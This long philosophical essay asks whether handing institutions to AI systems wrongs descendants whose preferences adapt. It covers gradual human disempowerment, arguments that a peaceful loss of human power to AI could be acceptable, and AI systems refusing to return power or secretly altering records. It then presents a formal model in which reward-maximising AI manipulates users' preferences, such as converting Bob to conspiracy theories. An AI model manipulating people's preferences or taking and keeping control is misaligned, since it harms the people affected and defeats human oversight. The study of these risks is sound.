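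Barry's reaction to the plastic trees is in tension with this. If future people's idea of a good life has room for plastic trees, their contentment seems horrible only by our idea of one. Barry could answer that it is horrible because they never had the chance to prefer real trees. By that reasoning, the heirs have a complaint if they never had a real chance to prefer self-government, but not if they had that chance and declined it.

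Barry may be able to criticise the heirs' world without appealing to open options. The course notes on his paper, *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, list the "vital interests" that he thinks justice must protect first, including health, raising a family, and taking part in social and political life. The notes add that people are responsible for what they choose but not for what they inherit. Heirs who had no part in a vote for a handover can therefore complain about it, even though the founders who voted for it cannot. A preference theorist will ask why taking part in political life is a vital interest of people who don't want to do it.

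### Which options should stay open?

Almost any large decision closes some options and opens others. In Zwarthoed's example, a generation might let the golden-cheeked warbler die out but develop a vaccine against the common cold. We need a way to measure options before we can say whether later generations have fewer of them.

Counting options does not work. It treats choosing whether to brush your teeth before or after a shower as being as important as choosing a religion. Amartya Sen noted that it also rates three terrible options as highly as three excellent ones. AI-run institutions might easily score well on this measure, since a richer society offers more things to do.

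We could instead value a set of options by the one a person likes best, but then there is no reason to provide the rest. One reply is that we do not know what future people will want, so we should leave them several options. Suppose they are equally likely to want human direction or AI direction, and would rate the one they want at 8 and the other at 3. They can get 8 if both stay open, but get 5.5 on average if only one does. This is a good argument for keeping options open as long as what they want does not depend on what we leave them. But Zwarthoed points out that preferences adapt. If future people will come to want whatever they have, a single option also gives them 8.

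She finds a better measure in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) by the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz describes an autonomous person as an author of her own life, who needs certain mental abilities, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and adequate options. He imagines a man who falls into a pit with enough food to live there for good, but who can make only trivial choices. He also imagines a woman who shares a small island with a dangerous animal. Her choices matter too much, because any of them could kill her and she can think about nothing else.

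Adequate options must also be varied. Together they should let a person use all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, stimulating the senses, engaging the imagination and affections, and occupying the mind. She must also be free to leave any of these capacities undeveloped. This standard does not depend on what people want, so adaptation cannot lower it.

Zwarthoed admits that a world of gyms, computer games and mathematics might meet this standard. She therefore argues that people must be able to develop each capacity *fully* if they choose, and that living things may help in a way that nothing artificial can, because no human designed them. Part of her evidence is a study in which students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after time in a city or relaxing in a man-made setting. She concedes that a well-designed artificial place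 might have the same effect. Such studies also compare people who see more nature with people who see less, and they can't test a world with none because nobody has yet lived in one.

### Does self-government use capacities that nothing else does?

The heirs seem to have adequate options in Raz's sense. They can choose careers and partners, raise children, change religion or write symphonies. His list of capacities does not include politics, and his subject is a person's control over her own life. If autonomy requires only that control, personal choice is enough, provided the AI systems do not manipulate it.

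The best argument on the other side comes from John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagined a good despot with superhuman energy who managed all the affairs of a passive people, and asked what sort of human beings would grow up under him. Mill thought people develop by taking part in public business. A juror or parish officer has to weigh interests other than her own, and most private work gives her little practice at that.

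Serving on a tennis club's committee gives her some practice in making decisions with others, but a member who loses an argument can leave the club. Citizens have to make decisions that bind those who disagree, and they share responsibility for what happens to strangers. AI administrators could set up councils for the heirs to practise in, but if the administrators quietly corrected every serious mistake, the councillors would not carry that responsibility.

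Most citizens of today's democracies do very little governing, which is a difficulty for this argument. If voting every few years is too little to develop their capacities, existing institutions already fail them. A defender of self-direction can reply that citizens can do more if they want to, and Raz requires only that people have the option. But researchers would still have to show that people who take no part in politics fail to develop some capacity that work, family life and friendship do not develop equally well. The case for self-government is plausible, but it has even less evidence than the case for trees.

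If the option to take back control does matter, a legal right to do so may not be enough to preserve it for the heirs. Zwarthoed considers a similar proposal, to cut down the forests and keep seeds in a bank in case anyone wants trees later. She objects that people who have never seen a tree are less likely to make the effort to plant one, so the seeds do not give them the same option as a forest. Heirs who have never seen people govern may also be less likely to use their legal right. They would have a more genuine option if some towns still ran their own affairs.

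### Unpopular or impossible?

In *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, Clark (2020) tries to criticise the plastic world without relying on human capacities. She assumes that its people have adequate options and does not claim that a life close to nature is better than any other. She starts from the liberal idea, which John Rawls developed, that a just society stays neutral between ways of life. Such a society gives people things that are useful whatever they want, such as income and basic liberties. Not everyone needs forests, so Rawls thought justice does not require a society to keep them.

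Clark argues that neutrality supports the opposite conclusion. A generation that destroys every forest decides in advance that nobody will ever live a life that needs one. Hardly anyone now wants to be a samurai, but an enthusiast can still have a sword made and try, whereas nobody can be a birdwatcher once there are no birds. She concludes that we may justly let a way of life become unpopular, but not make it impossible.

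This can happen through a series of fair decisions. A town with a hundred acres of forest votes to cut down one acre for a basketball factory, and a year later another for a museum. Nobody will tear down the factory to bring back the trees, but the town can always vote to cut more. After fifty such votes, half the forest is gone, and younger residents think of fifty acres as normal. Something similar could happen in a city that hands its offices to AI systems one at a time. Each transfer might be reasonable but would be hard to reverse once the people who knew the work had retired.

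People could revive self-government, like the samurai's life, with old books and some practice. It would become impossible only if the AI systems refused to give up power. But unlike the samurai's life, which one person could take up with little help, self-government needs many people to take part. If one person in a later generation wants it and her neighbours do not, she cannot have it, even if the AI systems are willing to give up power. Clark's distinction between unpopular and impossible is therefore less useful for things that people can only do together.

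Neutrality also restricts the founders. Some people may come to value life under competent AI direction, and a constitution that permanently banned it would make that life impossible. Clark's standard therefore supports keeping any handover reversible, not forbidding one. Someone must still decide how broadly to describe a way of life. Clark notes that "being outside" is so broad that we could hardly take it away from anyone, while a right to ski at one particular resort would demand too much. Likewise, people under AI direction might keep "having some say" through a village council, but they would no longer be "deciding the course of society".

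### Would the heirs have existed otherwise?

All these standards assume that the founders can wrong the heirs. The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*, casts doubt on that. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had never met, or had conceived a few months later, we would never have existed. Parfit asked how many people could truly say that they would exist even if nobody had invented railways and cars. A handover to AI systems would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, probably nobody alive would have existed without it.

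Suppose an heir complains that the founders should have kept people in charge. If they had, she would never have lived. Her life is well worth living, so the handover has not made her worse off. If wronging someone means making her worse off, the founders have not wronged her. Crespi (2011), in *What's Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?*, concludes more generally that, on conventional ethical premises, we have no obligations to future generations.

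Few people would accept this about radioactive waste. One way to avoid it is to compare outcomes instead of looking for a victim. When only one of two equally large populations will exist, the outcome is worse if it is the one with worse lives, even though nobody in it could have had a better life. This comparison fits the preference view easily, because that view is about outcomes. But in the invented figures from the start, heirs raised under AI direction are one point more satisfied than the people who would have lived in their place, so the comparison favours the handover unless the founders' wishes also count.

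Another answer is that we can wrong someone by leaving her below a level that everybody is owed, even if she would not otherwise exist. Mill defined injustice as requiring "some assignable person who is wronged", which Barry noted would make it impossible to treat future generations unjustly. A minimum level avoids this difficulty because we compare the heir's life with a standard, not with another life she might have had. Vital interests and adequate options could both set such a level.

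The non-identity problem also takes time to arise. A child who is five years old at the handover would have existed either way, so she could have grown up under human government. But if she is content, and slightly more satisfied than she would have been, she still has no complaint on the preference view. Contentment is therefore a greater obstacle to her complaint than non-identity.

### Power over successors

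In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis made a complaint that does not depend on anyone being worse off. He argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really a power that some people hold over others, and earlier generations over later ones. Meyer (2008) points out in *Intergenerational Justice* that remote future people cannot exercise such power over us.

Lewis imagined a generation that learns to use eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleases. The descendants would inherit wonderful machines, but he thought they would be weaker than their ancestors, because the people he called the Conditioners would already have decided how the descendants would use those machines.

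Lewis did not object to passing on values as such. Traditional teachers, he thought, handed on standards that they themselves had to obey, much as grown birds teach young ones to fly. The Conditioners are more like poultry keepers, who raise young birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Founders who teach their children to govern themselves can claim to be acting like the grown birds. AI systems that taught children to like AI direction because it made the children easier to administer would be acting like the poultry keepers, and the children's happiness would not justify it.

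But the heirs' institutions might shape what they want without anyone intending it, and then there would be no Conditioners to accuse. Lewis partly foresaw this. He expected that planners who had rejected traditional morality would have only their own impulses to follow, so nature would end up ruling everyone. In gradual disempowerment, competition between companies and states would play a role similar to nature's.

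The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the book in *On the Abolition of Man* (2024), one of a series of essays on how far people should try to control the values of a future with advanced AI. He thinks Lewis is mostly wrong. Lewis held that people who see values as part of nature, with no objective morality above them, must become tyrants if they try to shape the values of others. Carlsmith replies that such people can still care about not being tyrants. They can distinguish reasoning with someone from brainwashing him, and refuse to brainwash anyone, without settling where morality comes from.

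This is a good reply when the other person already has values and can argue back, but it gives less guidance about people who do not exist yet. Every child grows up under some institutions, and these shape her whether or not anybody plans it, so the shaping alone cannot be what wrongs her. How far she can later resist it seems more important. Lewis observed that each generation limits its predecessors' power by rebelling against what they left. Human teachers also grow old and die, and their pupils replace them. AI-run schools might never have to be replaced, and could go on correcting each new generation's rebellion.

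### What can a preference theorist accept?

A pure preference view can accept Krieger's conclusion about people who really no longer want anything that real trees would provide better. It can also accept the argument for leaving several options open when nobody knows what later people will want. That argument has some force in the heirs' case, because adaptation may be incomplete and some heirs may long for a say. Carlsmith's objection to brainwashing also fits the view, if the reason is that people do not want to be brainwashed.

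The other objections depend on rejecting the view that only preferences count. Tribe appeals to principles outside our wants, and Sagoff to a duty to a tradition. Barry's vital interests, Raz's adequate options and Clark's neutrality would all protect something for the heirs whether or not the heirs or anyone else wanted it. Lewis's complaint would stand even if every generation were delighted with how its predecessors had shaped it. A preference theorist can use these arguments only by restating them as claims about what somebody wants. For example, if the founders want their descendants to have a real choice, that wish may count, but the founders rather than the heirs would then have the complaint.

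A preference theorist can partly base the claim that the heirs are wronged on their idealised preferences, meaning what they would want if they had experienced the alternatives. An heir who spent some years in a self-governing town might come to prefer it, which would suggest that she had been missing something. But she might also be relieved to return home, and a preference theorist would then have to agree that nobody had wronged her.

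## How can adaptation be told apart from a legitimate change of mind?

In 1959, Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted in favour by about the same margin. Most of the men entitled to vote in 1971 had been old enough to vote in 1959, so many of them must have changed their minds. Hardly anyone in Switzerland now wants to reverse the 1971 decision.

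Founders who hope to protect their wish for human self-direction have to account for earlier generations, who cared as strongly about rank, religious uniformity and male rule and wanted their descendants to go on caring. Most people are glad that the descendants stopped. If an earlier generation's wishes bind later ones, those wishes should have bound us too, unless self-direction differs from them in a way that a preference theorist can recognise.

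One difference between male rule and the founders' wish is that male rule required women to obey, and many of them objected at the time. In 1929, almost 250,000 people in Switzerland signed a petition for women's suffrage, so the 1971 vote gave people something they had wanted for decades. The founders' wish does not subordinate any group that is waiting for it to end.

Another difference is whether people can reverse the change. The Swiss could reverse the decision of 1959 because they kept the power to vote again. A society can likewise found a new state church if it misses the one it gave up, but it may have no means of reversing any decision once it has given up governing itself. Delegation would then become disempowerment by the definition Sienicki and Sienicki use. This argument does not assume that self-direction is good in itself. But it supports only keeping the ability to take power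 back, so it is a weak objection to AI administrators who would return power whenever a majority asked for it.

### Would it be worse than the decline of the aristocracy?

In January 2025, replying to Kulveit and colleagues in an online discussion of their paper, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing. The aristocracy lost much of its influence because of the Industrial Revolution, yet few people regret that. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people became better off. Similarly, people could lose power relative to AI systems and still gain by trading with them.

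Barnett added that AI systems may have aims that matter morally. We let children grow up and pursue their own goals as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully, and he thinks we should treat such AI systems the same way. He doubts that a preference utilitarian has any reason to put human welfare first at all costs, because caring whether a mind is made of cells or silicon seems arbitrary to him.

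Another participant, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they could own land, businesses and investments and live on the proceeds, as retired people do. He said the law would protect them, just as it now protects each of us against the far greater combined power of everyone else. Turner doubted that human laws could bind systems much more capable than people. He also expected AI systems to manage capital better and eventually to own all of it. David Duvenaud, in his interview with Wiblin, cites the English aristocracy as a warning. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth.

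The heirs are assumed to be prosperous, so in their case who gained power matters more than the dispute about property. The aristocracy lost power to commoners who had long lived under its rule and wanted a say. Barnett's comparison works only if AI systems, like the commoners, have wants of their own that count. If they do, the preference view has to include them, and they might come to outnumber people so heavily that the disagreement between founders and heirs would hardly affect the total.

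But the commoners already existed and already wanted more. Most of the AI systems in question do not exist yet, and their makers will largely determine what they want. Building systems that want to govern, and then letting them govern, resembles giving Kate a pill that makes her want a red tree. This part of Barnett's argument should not persuade anyone who thinks Kate gains nothing from the pill. But if she does gain, almost any change could be justified by building enough beings who want it.

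### Have values always drifted?

The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader argument that does not depend on AI systems having wants that count. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he starts from anthropologists' finding that culture can shape people in very different ways. Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, roughly as fast as technology and the economy. He expects economic change to become more than fifty times faster within about a century, so our descendants would soon have very different values from ours even if nobody had invented AI. Hanson also thinks that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming.

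Hanson applies the point to AI in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Some people fear AI because nobody can predict what a mind will want long after its training. He replies that, by the same reasoning, they would have to fear any descendants changed by training or natural selection. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that AI systems are our descendants, since people now pass on more through culture than through DNA, and AI systems will inherit human tastes for music, friendship and even democracy. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he accepts that people might live comfortably but no longer be central to running civilisation. He notes that many critics find this unacceptable, even if AI systems earned their position under the rules that now decide which people run things.

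Hanson is probably right that the founders could not keep their values unchanged for many generations just by avoiding AI, but that doesn't mean they should welcome every change. For most of history, many children died before the age of five, and nobody thinks these deaths were acceptable because they were common.

The need to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, also limited past drift. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that this limit would disappear once AI replaced human labour.

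Hanson himself does not think that drift is safe. In *Our Big Oops*, he writes that three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease eliminated those that developed harmful customs. Today a single elite culture dominates the world and cultures rarely die, so he fears that harmful customs are accumulating, especially those that lead people to have few children. But he judges a way of life by whether it helps a lineage survive. The heirs could meet that standard and still have lost something the founders wanted, or fail it even though everyone had what they wanted.

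Writers also disagree about how much people of the past would object to the present. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a conversation between Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of our world and find much to like in it. Hanson suggested setting aside the gains in health and wealth and considering only changes in attitude, such as abandoning the old gods, deferring less to elders, and caring more about romance than about family duty. Mowshowitz replied that many of the old customs were practical, so someone who worshipped Apollo to get results would not mind that we had stopped if he learned that worship made no difference. Hanson answered that most people have not regarded their attitudes to marriage, war or death as means to an end.

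If Mowshowitz is right, much of what looks like a change in people's basic wants was really a change in how they pursued those wants. This would not reassure the founders, who want self-direction for its own sake.

In another essay from the series that discusses C. S. Lewis, Carlsmith asks whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. If we could convince him that nobody is, he would see that preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with such changes. Carlsmith replies that, in that case, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after full reflection. If we then followed their example and did not make future values more like ours, we would be accepting a future that would horrify us after full reflection, and Carlsmith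 sees no reason to call that good.

### What would people want if they knew more?

Carlsmith's test relies on idealised preferences, and John Harsanyi gave the best-known account of these. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for humanity as a whole, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. This is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. A powerful AI system would act on these wishes only where they coincided.

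Idealisation can account for many historical preferences. Many supporters of male rule believed that women could not reason about public affairs, and many who wanted religious uniformity believed that heretics would lead their neighbours to hell. Without these beliefs, they might have lost much of their desire for male rule or religious uniformity. A preference theorist can therefore say that the Swiss voters of 1959 were mistaken about what they wanted, without claiming that male rule is bad regardless of what people want.

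The founders and heirs might still disagree even if both were fully informed. Bykvist explains that what someone would care about if she were informed and rational still depends on her psychological make-up and on what kind of person she is, so her ideal preferences can change when she does. Suppose full information moves each group of heirs' ratings one point closer to the other group's. Heirs raised under AI direction would then rate human direction at 4 and AI direction at 7, while heirs raised under human direction would rate human direction at 6 and AI direction at 4. Each group would still prefer the institutions it grew up under.

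One could avoid this by defining ideal preferences as those of someone who cares about things exactly as much as they are really worth, in which case everybody would have the same ideal preferences. But Bykvist points out that the preferences would then add nothing to the theory, because the worth of things would have to be settled first. A preference theorist who accepted this definition would in effect have adopted a list of objective goods.

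A further difficulty with Yudkowsky's proposal is that somebody must choose when to extrapolate. The result might support human direction if it is based on the volition of the founders, but not if it is based on that of people living a century after the handover. The procedure also doesn't specify what to do where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, which could leave existing institutions in place.

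Informing people without influencing them is also hard. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die. Anyone who briefed the heirs on self-government would have to choose whether to begin with the Swiss petition or with a week of committee minutes, and that choice could affect what the heirs prefer.

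### How did the change come about?

Another approach is to judge a change of mind by how it happened, not by whether the new values are better. Nora Ammann takes this view in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, where she argues that people's values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. The approach appeals to preference theorists, who have no independent standard for calling one set of values better than another.

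Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he starts to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley watches whatever a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate because he chose to pursue it and, unlike Elsa, could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Finley's case is mixed, since nobody used coercion, but the system served a company's interests and may have made it harder for Finley to stop.

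Many of the Swiss voters resembled Daniel. From 1959 onwards, one canton after another let women vote in its own elections, so men elsewhere could see the results and were still free to vote no in 1971. Some may have changed their minds only because they were tired of seeming backward to foreigners, which is closer to adaptation.

The test fits the heirs less well. Daniel already had tastes of his own and some sense that jazz might be worth the effort, whereas a child starting school has no view about who should govern and cannot halt her upbringing. By this standard, nobody's first values are self-determined, including the founders'. Ammann says her account still needs testing on parenting and education, but it can be used to judge what happens later. If a grown heir became curious about self-government, she should be able to explore it as freely as Daniel explored jazz.

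Choosing institutions is not in itself brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create a person called Sally. If you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who has different values, you haven't brainwashed Sally. Likewise, founders may keep human institutions and have self-governing heirs, or hand over power and have contented ones, but neither choice brainwashes the heirs who would have existed under the other. A complaint about brainwashing has to be about what the institutions do to children who already exist.

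Ammann thinks AI systems should also avoid preventing legitimate changes in what people want. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes how a simple measure, such as a student's grade average, can narrow people's attention until they no longer notice what the measure leaves out. AI administrators who judged a city by its waiting times and clean streets could have this effect without trying to persuade anyone. An heir who would have loved arguing with her neighbours about a new road might never discover that she enjoys it. The same principle counts against founders who would stop people from learning to value AI direction.

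Ammann accepts that her test is strict. Pressing a button that would instantly make everyone in the world peaceful would normally fail the test, because people could not steer or undo the change. Someone who cares only about satisfied preferences will find that result hard to justify.

The test also requires information that may be missing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgements shift gradually while they are giving feedback to guide an AI system. The system should follow the shift if they are working out what they really think, but disregard it if it is only noise. Telling the difference requires understanding what caused the shift, which may not be clear from the judgements alone.

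The philosopher John Christman argued in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. The process must not have suppressed her ability to reflect, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Colburn objects to influences that work only while they stay hidden, whereas Christman asks whether she would reject the desire on learning how it arose. His test applies even if she noticed nothing at the time. This makes it useful for judging influence by AI, since Teng and colleagues suggest that people may be unaware of a chatbot's effect on their moral judgements.

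Suppose an heir learns that her school chose stories about wise AI assistants because children who liked them were easier to manage. Her liking for AI direction fails the test if learning this makes her angry and she would have resisted the choice at the time, but it probably passes if she doesn't mind.

But what she would resist depends on what she has learned to object to. Teachers who praised efficiency above everything else may have taught her that ease of administration is an excellent reason for choosing a story. Christman's condition about reflection should exclude an education that made her unable to question this, but it is much less clear that it excludes one that left her fully able to question it and gave her different standards for answering. A founder could also have no objection on learning that governments around 1900 taught children to be proud citizens partly because they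 wanted soldiers, so both generations may meet the condition.

### Does later approval settle it?

People who lived through a change may be glad of it whether or not it was legitimate, so their gladness is a weak defence of the change, though a common one. Carlsmith observes that basically everyone who comes to exist with some set of values is glad that nobody aimed for different ones. The Swiss are glad that women can vote, but if we accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we had not taken more control.

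Conditioning may even produce approval more reliably than a fair process does. Suppose we think the heirs are as likely to have formed their views fairly as to have been conditioned. Suppose also that 80 per cent of people would approve of AI direction after a fair process and 99 per cent after conditioning, and that the heirs' answers are otherwise independent. If we ask ten heirs and all approve, the chance that the process was fair falls from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent. If two of the ten disapprove, the chance rises instead to about 99 per cent.

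These figures are invented, and a clever conditioner could leave a few dissenters on purpose. People can also reach near-unanimity without being conditioned. Almost nobody in Switzerland now opposes votes for women, and we can trust that change because of how it happened. Women had asked for the vote long before they got it, and later conditioning could not have produced their petition of 1929. Men who had once refused them the vote came to support it after seeing it work. In the heirs' case, the equivalent evidence would be founders who came to accept AI direction after living near a city that had tried it.

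### Can anyone apply the tests fairly?

The founders' belief in self-direction also had causes. Kanwal and Tran note in *Constructive Alignment* that some democratic theorists consider teaching people to take part in civic life a core responsibility of institutions. Hanson suggests in *Our Big Oops* that prosperity is returning people to the habits of foragers, which he says include democracy. If someone dismisses the heirs' contentment because of where it came from, the heirs can reply that the founders' love of elections came from school lessons and rising incomes.

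Philosophers call this kind of attack a debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine those that challenge values on the basis of their evolutionary origins, and ask what they mean for aligning AI. Preference theorists have difficulty using such arguments, because an origin unrelated to truth discredits a belief, but an intrinsic want is neither true nor false. They can discount a want because of its origin only if the person who has it objects to having wants that arose in that way, and that person's upbringing affects whether they object.

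The choice of test is open to the same suspicion. People do better on every test except later approval if they reflect, question and judge for themselves, habits that self-governing societies admire. The heirs might care more about whether a change made people calmer and kinder. The founders cannot show that this is the wrong question without using standards their own society taught them.

Some safeguards do not require anyone to decide first which values are better. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), the more power an AI system has over what people want, the more we should require that people know about its influence, endorse it on reflection, and can contest and reverse it. The heirs would need access to rival views, reliable records of earlier views, and a real chance to change course.

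Rival views probably help most when people can see someone living by them. In the conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson says that arguments seldom change people's values and people mostly go along with the world as it changes. If he is right, a self-governing town nearby would help a curious heir more than a library of the founders' speeches. Records would still let her check what her institutions tell her about the past, but only if the AI systems that keep them cannot secretly alter them.

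It is easier to promise people a chance to reverse course than to verify that they have one. One way to test this would be to have people run a city's water supply without AI for one year in every ten. If they couldn't keep the water running, the city's right to take back control would be of little practical use.

None of this fully avoids the circularity, because people also learn to value a way out. But the heirs have their own reason to want one. Whatever they care about, they would want to know if their institutions stopped providing it, and to be able to act on that. They can see this without liking politics, although they may still decide that AI systems can monitor one another better than people can, and that a year of unreliable water is too much to accept.

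The same safeguards would apply to the founders, who would have to let some towns try AI direction and let their grandchildren move there. Suppose the grandchildren and their descendants stayed, even though there were self-governing towns nearby and they could move back, as others had. The founders could still regret that choice, but they would have little reason left to call it adaptation.

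## What would AI systems do if told to serve past, present or future preferences?

Engineers usually train an AI system to score as high as possible on some measure of what people want, and they normally treat that measure as fixed. But a system that can change what people want can also raise its score by making them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues, who invented the case of Alice and her diet, built a mathematical model of such systems and compared eight rules about whose preferences the systems should serve. Several of these rules closely match the philosophers' answers, so the model can show what an AI system would do if its designers took those answers literally.

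### A model in which the AI can change the person

The analysis starts with the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes a series of decisions. At each step the world is in a state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and the AI receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

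In the standard model, R never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's frame of mind, θ. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible frames of mind
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action *a* leads to world *s′* and frame of mind θ′, starting from *s* and θ
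- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in frame of mind θ gives to that step.

Because of T, one action can change both the world and the person. For example, if an AI administrator replaces a town meeting with an app, that changes how the town makes decisions, and after a few years it may also change how much the residents care about meetings.

A frame of mind, θ, includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards from people's behaviour cannot reliably separate the three. So if a founder learns that AI administrators run the buses well, her θ changes even if her preferences stay the same.

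If one policy is best according to every frame of mind the person could come to have, the AI can follow it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which frames of mind count when policies are scored, because the mathematics does not settle this. That decision turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which engineers already know how to handle.

In the model, an AI influences a person if her frame of mind develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy under it influences her, even if only as a side effect.

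### When does it pay to change Bob?

In the main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary frame of mind. In that ordinary frame of mind, Bob scores a step 10 if the AI does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores a step −100 if the AI does nothing and 100 if it shows him conspiracy theories.

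Suppose the AI adds up the score Bob gives each step at the time. Leaving him alone for H steps scores 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, for a total of 100H − 200.

| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

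With these payoffs, converting Bob is the best choice when the horizon is at least three steps. The paper's main text gives the same threshold, but an appendix lists converting him as the best choice at every horizon.

Theorem 1 generalizes the point. It covers finite cases without chance, in which a person has two possible frames of mind and can never return from the second to the first. Suppose some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it. Then, over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes the person, because the initial loss occurs only once.

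The same arithmetic would apply to a handover that nobody can reverse. With the invented figures given at the start, the two futures score equally after six generations of heirs, so an AI system that planned for five generations would leave people in charge, but one that planned for seven would take over.

One could object that −100 understates how much ordinary Bob would hate spending his life as a conspiracy theorist, and that his score should get worse the further ahead the AI plans. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither Bob would have a reason to stop.

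Adding up the scores people give at the time can also go against what a person wants in every mood. To adapt another case from the paper, suppose a woman gives being left alone a 5 and being influenced a 0. Influence would put her in an excitable mood, in which she gives being left alone a 25 and being influenced a 20. She prefers to be left alone in both moods, but all her scores are higher in the excitable one. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Bykvist's diagonalism can likewise overrule a woman who prefers her childhood at every age.

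A second example has the same mathematics as Bob's (an appendix gives the full payoffs). Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while tired but welcomes once she has energy. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. No rule that uses only the payoffs can do both, because the payoffs are the same in both cases. The founders see the heirs as like Bob, while a defender of AI-run institutions sees them as like Diana.

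### Eight objectives

In the table below, r(t, θ) is the score that a person in frame of mind θ would give step *t*. The person's first frame of mind is θ₀, the one at step *t* is θₜ, and the last is θ_H. The sums run over all steps.

Carroll and colleagues write about one person and only suggest that a society's combined preferences could replace that person's. The last column applies their suggestion using the invented figures, treating each generation as one step and assuming that people stay in charge if the AI does nothing.

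| Objective | What the AI maximises | Whose preferences count | Result for the founders' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Σ r(t, θ₀) | The founders' | Human direction |
| Real-time | Σ r(t, θₜ) | Each generation's for its own time, as in diagonalism | AI direction from seven generations of heirs |
| Final | Σ r(t, θ_H) | The last generation's | AI direction |
| Natural shifts | Σ over t and θ of P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) × r(t, θ) | Those people would have had without the AI | Human direction |
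| Constrained | Σ r(t, θₜ), using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would have been | Each generation's, without influence | Human direction |
| Myopic | r(t, θₜ) for the current step only | Those of whoever is alive now | Whichever is already in place |
| Privileged | Σ r(t, θ*) for one chosen θ* | Idealised preferences, if θ* is the ideal | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No total; every possible θ must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Everyone's, with a veto | Human direction |

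Five of the eight keep people in charge if they are already in charge, but most do so by favouring either people's initial preferences or the existing situation. The extension to societies adds a danger. Carroll and colleagues point out that in an earlier model of collective choice, the best policy may begin with actions everybody dislikes if these lead people to agree later.

### Holding on to the first preferences

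An AI system that serves people's initial preferences seems to have no reason to change them, because satisfying later preferences doesn't count toward its objective. But it does have a reason to stop people from changing their minds. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record what he wants, the system's best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he happens to recover. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because as a conspiracy theorist he would ask for more of the same. Similarly, a system that took its objective from the heirs would defend AI direction as firmly as a system that took its objective earlier would have defended elections.

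Serving initial preferences can also change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant can motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates every further step at −10. But the AI is rewarded only according to his initial preferences, so it loses no reward when he changes his mind, and its best policy is to keep him writing.

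Something similar could happen to the founders' wish for self-direction. Few people attend council meetings now, so an AI system that served this wish might have to push them into public work. If the work put them off politics, the system would have to keep pushing them.

### Looking back from the end

The case for the final objective is that people often judge better in hindsight. But it gives earlier preferences no weight, so the AI loses nothing by overriding them. Under this objective, converting Bob is worthwhile even when there is only one step, because converted Bob rates that step 100, while ordinary Bob would have rated a quiet one only 10. For Derek, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, because his old ambition then returns and he looks back on the poems with approval.

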